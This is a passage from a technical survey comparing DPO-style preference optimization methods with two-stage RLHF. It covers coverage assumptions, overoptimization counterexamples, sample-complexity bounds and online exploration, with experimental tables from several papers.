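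- For every policy in $\Pi$ and every pair of responses to a prompt, the implicit reward difference $\beta\phi(z)-\beta\phi(z')$ is at most $V$ in absolute value, where $V\ge R$.

The theorem also treats $\Pi$ as finite, which a standard argument can relax, and it concerns the exact minimizer of the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ at once and up to an unspecified constant,

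$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\circ}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^\circ}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

Only the coverage of $\pi^\circ$ appears in the bound. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^\circ$, the last two terms are no larger than the first.

The proof has two ingredients. The first is that the loss is a maximum-likelihood fit of the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so $\hat r$ has a small error $\epsilon$ on pairs from the reference policy. The second is that $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized objective for its own implicit reward, which follows from running the derivation above in reverse. Combining this with the earlier decomposition of suboptimality gives

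$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \underbrace{\epsilon\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi^\circ)}+\beta\big(D_{\chi^2}(\pi^\circ)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ)\big)}_{\text{underestimate of }\pi^\circ\text{, plus its penalty}}+\underbrace{\epsilon\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)}-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of }\hat\pi\text{, minus its penalty}}.$$

The last part is a quadratic in $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)}$ and never exceeds $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, whatever policy training finds, so the bound does not depend on the coverage of $\hat\pi$. With a KL penalty alone, the last term would be $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi)$, which could be far too small to offset the error, as in the opening table.

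The assumption about $V$ limits every density ratio in $\Pi$ to roughly $V/\beta$, so it seems to require good coverage of every policy. Huang and colleagues argue that this restriction does not exclude the optimal policy under the combined penalty, which satisfies the limit with $V=2R$. This argument would not work for DPO, because the optimal KL-regularized policy can have a density ratio close to $e^{R/\beta}$.

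The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with $V^2e^{4R}$. At $V=2R$, this factor is about 220 for $R=1$ and about 49 billion for $R=5$. Tuning $\beta$ requires knowing $C^{\pi^\circ}$. Without it, the error bound is proportional to $C^{\pi^\circ}$ instead of its square root. If $C^{\pi^\circ}=100$, guaranteeing the same accuracy then takes 100 times as many comparisons.

### A case that no KL penalty handles well

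Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which changing $\beta$ does not keep DPO from failing. The problem has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. Two candidate reward functions both give $a_0$ a reward of 0.5 and $a_3$ a reward of 0. The true one gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, and the other swaps these two rewards.

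For large $n$, about 14% of datasets contain neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. The labels then fit both candidate rewards equally well, and training may select the wrong one. No algorithm could then reliably find $a_1$, but a good one should still do as well as always giving $a_0$, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2. With $n=1{,}000$, the wrong reward and $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives the worthless $a_2$ 96% of the time and loses 0.48 relative to that baseline. χPO gives $a_2$ about 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003.

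A larger $\beta$ would help DPO here, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large $\beta$ hurts it. DPO's loss is then at least of order $1/\log n$ for every $\beta$, while χPO's is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Increasing $n$ from a thousand comparisons to a million halves $1/\log n$ and divides $1/\sqrt n$ by about 32.

Their experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, a reference policy with 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three runs.

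| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO is much better when training is long or $\beta$ is small, although it also got worse after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Part of the gap at equal $\beta$ arises because χPO's penalty is stronger, and its policies did stay closer to the reference policy. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO. It also covers only one small model and one task.

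### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another proposal is to add a supervised loss to the DPO loss, which raises the probability of certain responses, usually the preferred ones in the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this might help. Suppose the reference policy gives responses $a$ and $b$ 45% of the time each and a third response, $c$, 10% of the time, and a single label prefers $a$ to $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when the probability of $b$ is zero, however the rest is divided between $a$ and the untested $c$, so the trained policy could give $c$ half the time. A supervised loss on $a$ prevents this by pushing the probability of $a$ to 1. Changing $\beta$ would not have this effect, because $\beta$ changes only how strongly each comparison affects the policy, while the supervised loss also changes the direction in which the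 policy moves.

Their theoretical case starts from a pessimistic problem. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average of a candidate reward $r$ under policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal L(r)$ for the logistic loss on the comparisons:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Each policy is evaluated under the reward function that gives it the lowest value while still fitting the labels reasonably well, and $\eta$ sets the balance between low value and fit. The baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ has the same role as the reference distribution in Zhan and colleagues' method. If the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class, the suboptimality falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy.

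Solving this directly is hard, so Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy then has the closed form from the first section, and substituting it leaves

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is DPO with a supervised loss on responses from $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

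Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach nearly the same loss by fitting a reward while penalizing the value that its best policy would achieve. They show this amounts to optimizing against the worst reward in a confidence set, without having to construct the set. Their theorem covers linear rewards. Its bound also contains a term for how well the data cover the learned policy, so it is not a pure single-policy guarantee.

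The swap is valid only under certain conditions on the reward class. Liu and colleagues assume that the class is compact and that, for any two rewards in it and any weighting, it contains a third whose objective value is no higher than the weighted average of theirs. The same third reward must work for every policy. A convex class, such as linear rewards with bounded weights, satisfies the second condition because it contains every weighted average of any two members.

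Huang and colleagues prove that the method can fail without convexity, as the four-response problem shows. Before the swap, the policy must do well under both candidate rewards. Always giving $a_0$ earns 0.5 under either one, while $a_2$ earns nothing under the first. After the swap, training picks a reward and then finds the best policy for it. The two candidates tie, so training may pick the wrong one and produce a policy that gives $a_2$. The supervised loss doesn't break the tie, because the best policies for the two rewards assign the same probabilities to $a_0$ and $a_3$, the only responses in the data.

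If the class also contained the average of the two candidates, the penalty would favor it because it predicts less reward. The resulting policy would give $a_0$ more than 99% of the time for $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$. Both sides' theorems are therefore correct, and the question is whether real reward models behave more like a convex class or a non-convex one. The functions a fixed-size network can represent do not form a convex class, but a large network can often approximate the average of two functions it represents. A class with only two members is also an extreme case. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that failures are common.

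The experimental support is modest. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without the supervised loss. GPT-4 preferred the versions trained with the loss in 56% and 54% of comparisons, on 150 examples each, a sample size at which chance alone produces deviations of about 4 points. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses during training, and the supervised loss clearly limited this effect.

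### When the responses come from other models

The guarantee for χPO requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, and the guarantee for the supervised method requires a baseline policy that the data cover. But developers often use responses from other models, whose probabilities they can't compute. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4.

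*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with disagreement between models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a small shift in the loss that makes the estimated reward differences more conservative. To answer a prompt, PEPO first adjusts the policies to put their implicit rewards on a common scale. It then takes the lowest probability that any of the $L$ adjusted policies gives each response and rescales the results to sum to 1.

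Suppose, ignoring that adjustment, that three policies give a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02, and give the only alternative 0.5, 0.95 and 0.98. The minimums are 0.02 and 0.5, so after rescaling PEPO gives the first response about 4% of the time, whereas averaging the policies would give it 19%. PEPO can sample without computing the rescaling over all possible responses, which nobody can do. It draws responses from one policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. In this example it accepts about half of the draws, but sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree.

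The theorem gives a single-policy guarantee without any knowledge of the data distribution or of the coverage coefficient. It applies only to finite sets of prompts and responses, with the bound

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\circ}\,e^R\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal Y|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. Suboptimality here refers to the KL-regularized objective. The bound treats every pair of responses as a separate quantity to estimate, so it is informative only when both sets are small. With 10 prompts and 10 responses, the factor $|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2$ is 1,000. With the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the bound is meaningless.

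The theorem also requires $L=\lceil\frac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2/\delta)\rceil$ policies, which is 35 in the small example at $\delta=0.05$ and more than 7,500 for the 100-token responses. In the experiments, two or three policies were enough to stop the win rate from falling during training. Using too many made results worse on two of the models because each policy was trained on less data. The theory therefore motivates the method but does not fully explain these results.

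Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model, taking each method at its best epoch. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PEPO won 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The theorem does not cover the faster approximation used in these runs, which combines the policies token by token. PEPO must also run several policies to generate each answer, and it does not produce a single model that developers could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

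## Direct preference optimization compared with a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that two-stage RLHF optimizes. The two methods have the same optimum under four premises:

- The policy class is unrestricted, meaning that it contains every distribution over responses.
- The reference policy has full support. It gives every response a positive probability, and the comparisons include all of them.
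- Both methods optimize exactly, with unlimited data.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

With an unrestricted class, every reward function is the implicit reward $\beta h_\pi$ of some policy, up to a shift for each prompt. DPO and reward-model training therefore minimize the same logistic loss over the same functions, and DPO returns the best policy for the fitted reward. The two methods agree even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the policy they agree on may then not be the best one.

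DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model can give different results when optimization is inexact. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes gradient descent for linear rewards and log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to a constant. After $t$ steps, its bound on the remaining error is proportional to $(1-1/n)^t$ for the reward model and $\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's bound needs about ten times as many steps to shrink by the same factor. But two-stage RLHF must also train a policy after the reward model, and neither rate applies to neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

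### Responses missing from the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, drop the premise of full support. They define two coverage conditions for data sampled from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

where $x$ ranges over prompts that can occur. Local KL-ball coverage requires this only near the reference policy:

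$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_\varepsilon\quad\text{for every policy with }\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon.$$

Global coverage is a form of the all-policy coverage defined earlier, with the largest density ratio in place of the average.

Their example of DPO failing has one prompt and three responses. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time and never gives $y_3$. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives $y_1$ 73% of the time and $y_2$ 27%. Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. Their probabilities fall to 66% and 24%, and the remaining 10% has to go to $y_3$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the regularized objective is $-\infty$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error would put 63% of the probability on $y_3$.

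The two errors are equal and cancel, so the implicit reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is exactly right. This policy therefore already minimizes the DPO loss, and more labels would not help. Earlier counterexamples relied on unbounded rewards or arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, but here both the rewards and the errors are bounded.

The infinite divergence is artificial, since a language model gives every response some probability. But DPO can fail in a similar way if $y_3$ is merely very rare, because overrating a rare response barely raises the error on the data, as with the invented biography earlier.

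### Why sampling from the policy controls the KL divergence

Theorists call the divergence in the objective, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse KL to distinguish it from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Estimating it requires samples from the trained policy. DPO evaluates the log-ratio only on responses in the dataset, so it can move probability to $y_3$ without penalty. During reinforcement learning, a policy that assigned $y_3$ a probability of 10% would soon sample it, and the penalty would push that probability back down.

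If the learned reward $\hat r$ lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, this gives a guarantee. Substituting the closed-form policy into the KL divergence and applying Jensen's inequality to $\log Z(x)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\Big)\ \le\ \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Two-stage RLHF therefore needs only local coverage at $\varepsilon=2R'/\beta$. When the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses is $\epsilon^2$, Song and colleagues bound suboptimality in the KL-regularized objective by a constant times $C_\varepsilon\,\epsilon$ for two-stage RLHF and by a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\,\epsilon$ for DPO.

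The limit on the reward is essential, because two-stage RLHF would fail on a version of the same example if $\hat r(y_3)$ could grow without bound. Developers commonly clip or normalize a reward model's scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural limit.

RLHF's advantage depends on how much smaller $C_\varepsilon$ is than $C_{\text{glo}}$, which the theorem does not establish. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20 nats. A policy within that limit could always give one response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million times, so $C_\varepsilon$ can still be very large. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty, which is consistent with the weakness of that penalty described in the previous section.

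### Adding sampled responses to DPO

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL term. The new responses need no labels and no reward model.

The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Standard deviations are over three runs.

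| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

HyPO clearly reduces KL divergence at both model sizes, but its gain in win rate is convincing only for the larger model. It had a lower win rate than PPO in a comparable experiment, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model might generalize better.

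They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before fine-tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The HyPO run also penalized length, so the KL term may not explain the whole difference. One pass over the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

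### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, but both can fall if the policy moves probability to other responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which this is the right outcome. The reference policy is uniform over three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(\frac12,\frac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the reward weights are 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published example lists the weights in the opposite order, which contradicts its conclusion.)

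Labelers compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and they almost always prefer $y_2$. Their labels show that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second adds 4.5 points, so a linear model correctly predicts that $y_3$ scores 4.5 points higher than $y_2$. At $\beta=1$, DPO raises the probability of $y_3$ from 33% to 99% and lowers that of $y_2$ from 33% to 1%.

Song and colleagues simulated responses with and without shared features. In the simulation with shared features, 100 responses were described by 16 features, and the data compared only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In the simulation without shared features, which had 500 responses, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but the data gave no information about which of those were good.

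A falling probability for preferred responses therefore does not by itself prove failure. The supervised loss from the previous section can also reduce the true reward, as it would in the three-response example by holding probability on $y_2$.

### A policy class too small for the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep the other premises and restrict the policy class. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of implicit rewards that the class can represent, and let $n_{x,a,b}$ be the number of times labelers compare $a$ with $b$ on prompt $x$. With accurate preference rates for every pair, DPO selects the reward

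$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{x,a,b}n_{x,a,b}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(a\succ b\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(a\succ b\mid x)\big).$$

If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and which pairs it fits well depends on the counts.

In their example, responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so the policy cannot rank both $a_1$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$. If labelers mostly compare $a_1$ with $a_3$, DPO makes $\theta$ positive to fit those labels, which lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response.

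The table shows the resulting policies at $\beta=1$ with unlimited labels. The reference policy has an average true reward of 2.

| Method | Comparisons | Probability of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% $a_1$–$a_3$, 5% each other pair | 54%, 16%, 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO | one third each pair | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO | 90% $a_1$–$a_2$, 5% each other pair | 19%, 50%, 31% | 2.20 |
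| Two-stage RLHF | any of these | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 |

Two-stage RLHF does better here because its reward model can give each response its own reward. RLHF learns the true reward differences from any of the three datasets, then finds the best policy that the single parameter allows. A reward model limited to the same one-parameter family would give the same policies as DPO, so having two stages would not improve the result by itself.

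The reference policy in this example has global coverage with $C_{\text{glo}}=3$. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO, while Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient when DPO's implicit reward is also accurate on the data. No policy in this class meets that condition, so both results are correct.

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. Language models have billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. The example doesn't show how much harm this does in practice.

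### An auxiliary correction

Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response during training and discards the offsets afterward. Unlimited offsets could fit every label without changing the policy, so they must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

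To first order, adding such an offset to the reward does not change which policy near the reference policy is best. The offsets can therefore account for the part of the reward that the policy class can't represent, and the policy parameters fit the rest.

In the example, the constraint requires $a_1$ and $a_2$ to have equal offsets. The offset on $a_3$ can then explain all comparisons with $a_3$, and $\theta$ only has to fit the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$. AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.5/\beta$ for every dataset in the table.

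The correction is accurate only for large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy. At $\beta=10$, AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.050$, close to the best value of about $-0.053$. At $\beta=1$, it still avoids the reversal but gives $\theta=-0.5$ when the best value is about $-1.0$, so its average reward is 2.20 instead of 2.42.

For large models, AuxDPO uses two offsets per comparison and replaces the exact constraint with a penalty computed on each batch. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. When the training comparisons were made from MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. AuxDPO's advantage was also large when only the last block of a model was trainable, as the theory would predict. But the experiments did not include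 two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it. The offsets may also help by reducing the effect of mislabeled comparisons.

### When the reward model is the weaker model

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods when either class can be too small. The table gives its results for the KL-regularized objective with unlimited data and exact optimization.

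| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO can perform better in the right-hand column because a poor reward model loses information before policy training starts. If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can represent the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well.

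Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is usually harder to represent than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so each choice must account for how the response is likely to end. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a correct answer earns 1 point while any other answer earns 0. If the reference model reaches a correct answer 50% of the time after one opening token and 10% of the time after another, the optimal policy depends on the values of these openings, which are $\log(0.5e+0.5)\approx0.62$ and $\log(0.1e+0.9)\approx0.16$. The reward model only has to score the finished answer, so it doesn't depend on either probability.

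Reward models, however, are often much smaller than policies. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. The argument about difficulty applies to models of similar size, so it doesn't show which class is too small in a particular project.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the table. Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing half of its blocks, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and a version of DPO that collects comparisons during training did better with the weak reward model. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. These experiments confirm the direction of the effects but do not show how large they would be in a large model.

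### How many comparisons each method needs

Nika and colleagues bound the loss of true reward relative to the best policy without a KL penalty, $\pi^{\text{opt}}$. The reward is linear in $d_R$ features and the policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features. Leaving out constants, coverage and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$\text{two-stage RLHF: }\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

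When $d_R=d_P=d$, the terms that depend on $n$ are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$, which is about 410,000 comparisons for $d=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.1$. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with fewer comparisons and DPO with more.

That conclusion does not hold if the two methods use the same features and the same $\beta$, and the reference policy is also log-linear. The losses are then identical after a change of variables, so both methods return the same policy unless a limit on the norm of the weights changes the solution. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this setting. Two-stage RLHF also achieves the faster $1/n$ rate for the KL-regularized objective, by the result of Wu and colleagues described earlier.

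The difference between $d_R$ and $d_P$ is more informative. DPO's bound gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks, and the best choice, $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, gives a bound of the same order. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward ($d_P = 4d_R$), DPO needs about four times as many comparisons as a separate reward model to get the same bound.

If the true reward differs from the best linear one by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, RLHF's bound increases by $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, which more data can't remove. DPO's bound increases by at most the smaller of $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*$ is the optimal regularized policy. Nika and colleagues propose shrinking the KL term by lowering $\beta$ as $n$ grows. This works only if the divergence stays bounded.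 As $\beta$ falls, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the best responses. If $\pi_{\theta^*}$ still gives worse responses a fixed probability, the divergence grows like $1/\beta$ and the KL term doesn't vanish.

Shi and colleagues find a gap even when both models have $d$ features and can represent their targets. Their task has responses of two tokens, and only $k$ of the reward's $d$ weights for the first token are nonzero. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. DPO can't, because the policy's weights for the first token also depend on what the reference model is likely to do next, which can make all of them nonzero. The mean squared error in reward differences has these rates:

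| Method | Rate | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most $k$ nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ | upper bound |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | upper bound |
| DPO, any estimator | $d/n$ | lower bound, for $n$ above roughly $d^2$ |

The advantage may be small in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's weights were enough. With $d=4{,}096$, $k\log d$ is then between about 1,400 and 2,600, so $d$ is only 1.6 to 2.9 times as large, and the unspecified constants could outweigh that difference. The lower bound for DPO also applies only when there are more than roughly 17 million comparisons. With that much data, the rate for the size penalty is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem proves a gap only for the estimator with at most $k$ nonzero weights, which is hard to compute.

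In another experiment, which trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially with few comparisons. This supports the claim that reward models need less data than DPO, but the experiment did not vary sparsity, so it doesn't test whether sparsity explains the difference.

### Conditions that favor each method

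A separate reward model is the better choice when the reward is simpler than the policy that maximizes it and the reward model is large enough to learn it. It is also safer when the comparisons leave out many responses that the policy could produce, provided its scores are bounded and developers can sample from the policy during training. It is also preferable when labelers saw some pairs more often than others, because a reward model that can fit every pair depends less on those counts.

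DPO has the advantage when the reward model would be much weaker than the policy, or when reinforcement learning would stop far from its optimum. It needs comparisons that represent a good policy's responses and make the trained policy unlikely to drift toward responses they don't cover. If sampling is practical but a second model is not, HyPO is a reasonable compromise.

A DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so developers can check some of this by comparing that reward's accuracy with a separate reward model's on new preference labels. The test responses should come from the trained policies, because held-out pairs from the original dataset would not show whether DPO has moved probability to responses that nobody compared.

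## Collecting comparisons while the model is being trained

Labelers can also compare responses during training. In each round, the current policy answers a prompt, a labeler compares that answer with another one, and developers refit the reward model or the policy to all the labels so far. If the policy drifts toward invented biographies like the one in the earlier example, labelers soon see them and reject them.

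When comparisons are collected during training, the algorithm no longer depends on a fixed dataset that covers a good policy. But labelers can only judge responses that some policy has produced, so the algorithm has to find good responses as well as learn which ones are good. Theorists call this the exploration problem.

### Regret

The usual measure of success is regret, the total suboptimality over $T$ rounds:

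$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^\circ)-J(\pi_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $\pi^\circ$ is the best policy. A regret bound also gives a sample complexity, because a policy picked at random from the $T$ rounds has an expected suboptimality of $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. If regret is at most $10\sqrt T$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds. If it is at most $10\log T$, about 650 rounds are enough. The guarantee applies to the randomly picked policy and not to the last one, which developers would normally keep.

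### Passive sampling, optimism and active choice

Passive sampling draws both responses from the current policy and relies on chance to produce something new. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail for a very long time. Suppose $\beta=0.01$ and a prompt has two responses. The common one has a reward of 0. The other has a reward of 1, but the reference policy produces it only once in 268,000 samples. The best KL-regularized policy would almost always give the better response, yet that response has a 37% chance of never appearing in the first 134,000 rounds. Until it does, labelers only compare the common response with itself, so nothing moves online DPO away from the reference policy. More generally, the loss can stay above 1/8 for $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds.

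Optimism treats uncertain responses as if they were good. With linear rewards, the uncertainty about a feature difference $z$ is

$$u_t(z)=\sqrt{z^\top\Big(I+\sum_{i<t}z_iz_i^\top\Big)^{-1}z},$$

where the $z_i$ are the feature differences that labelers have already compared. An optimistic algorithm takes $z$ to be the difference between a response's features and the reference policy's average features, and adds a multiple of $u_t(z)$ to the learned reward. Pessimism subtracts a similar quantity.

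The earlier decomposition of suboptimality shows why the sign changes. Pessimism removes the overestimate of the learned policy, which a fixed dataset may never correct. When the current policy produces the next responses to be labeled, the new labels tend to correct that overestimate, so optimism can leave it in place and remove the underestimate of the best policy instead. If feature differences have length at most 2, the compared pair's uncertainty can exceed 1 in at most $2d\log(1+4T/d)$ of $T$ rounds. For $d=4{,}096$ and a million rounds, this bound is about 56,000. For nonlinear rewards, the eluder dimension replaces $d$ and measures how often a new response can still be uncertain given the earlier ones.

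Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, implements optimism by adding one term to the DPO loss. This term lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. It resembles the supervised loss described earlier with the sign reversed, since that loss raises the probability of baseline responses.

Active choice uses the same measure to select pairs, asking labelers to compare the two responses whose feature difference has the largest $u_t$. Wu and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that choose the second response to be as uncertain as possible relative to the first. Active choice would quickly add the comparisons missing from the four-action dataset on which the greedy policy failed. With $n=10{,}000$, the uncertainty is 0.71 for pairs that differ in the first feature and 0.01 for the pair that labelers kept comparing. A hundred comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ would reduce the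 standard error of $\hat\theta_1$ to about 0.23, enough to show that the true parameter, −1, is negative.

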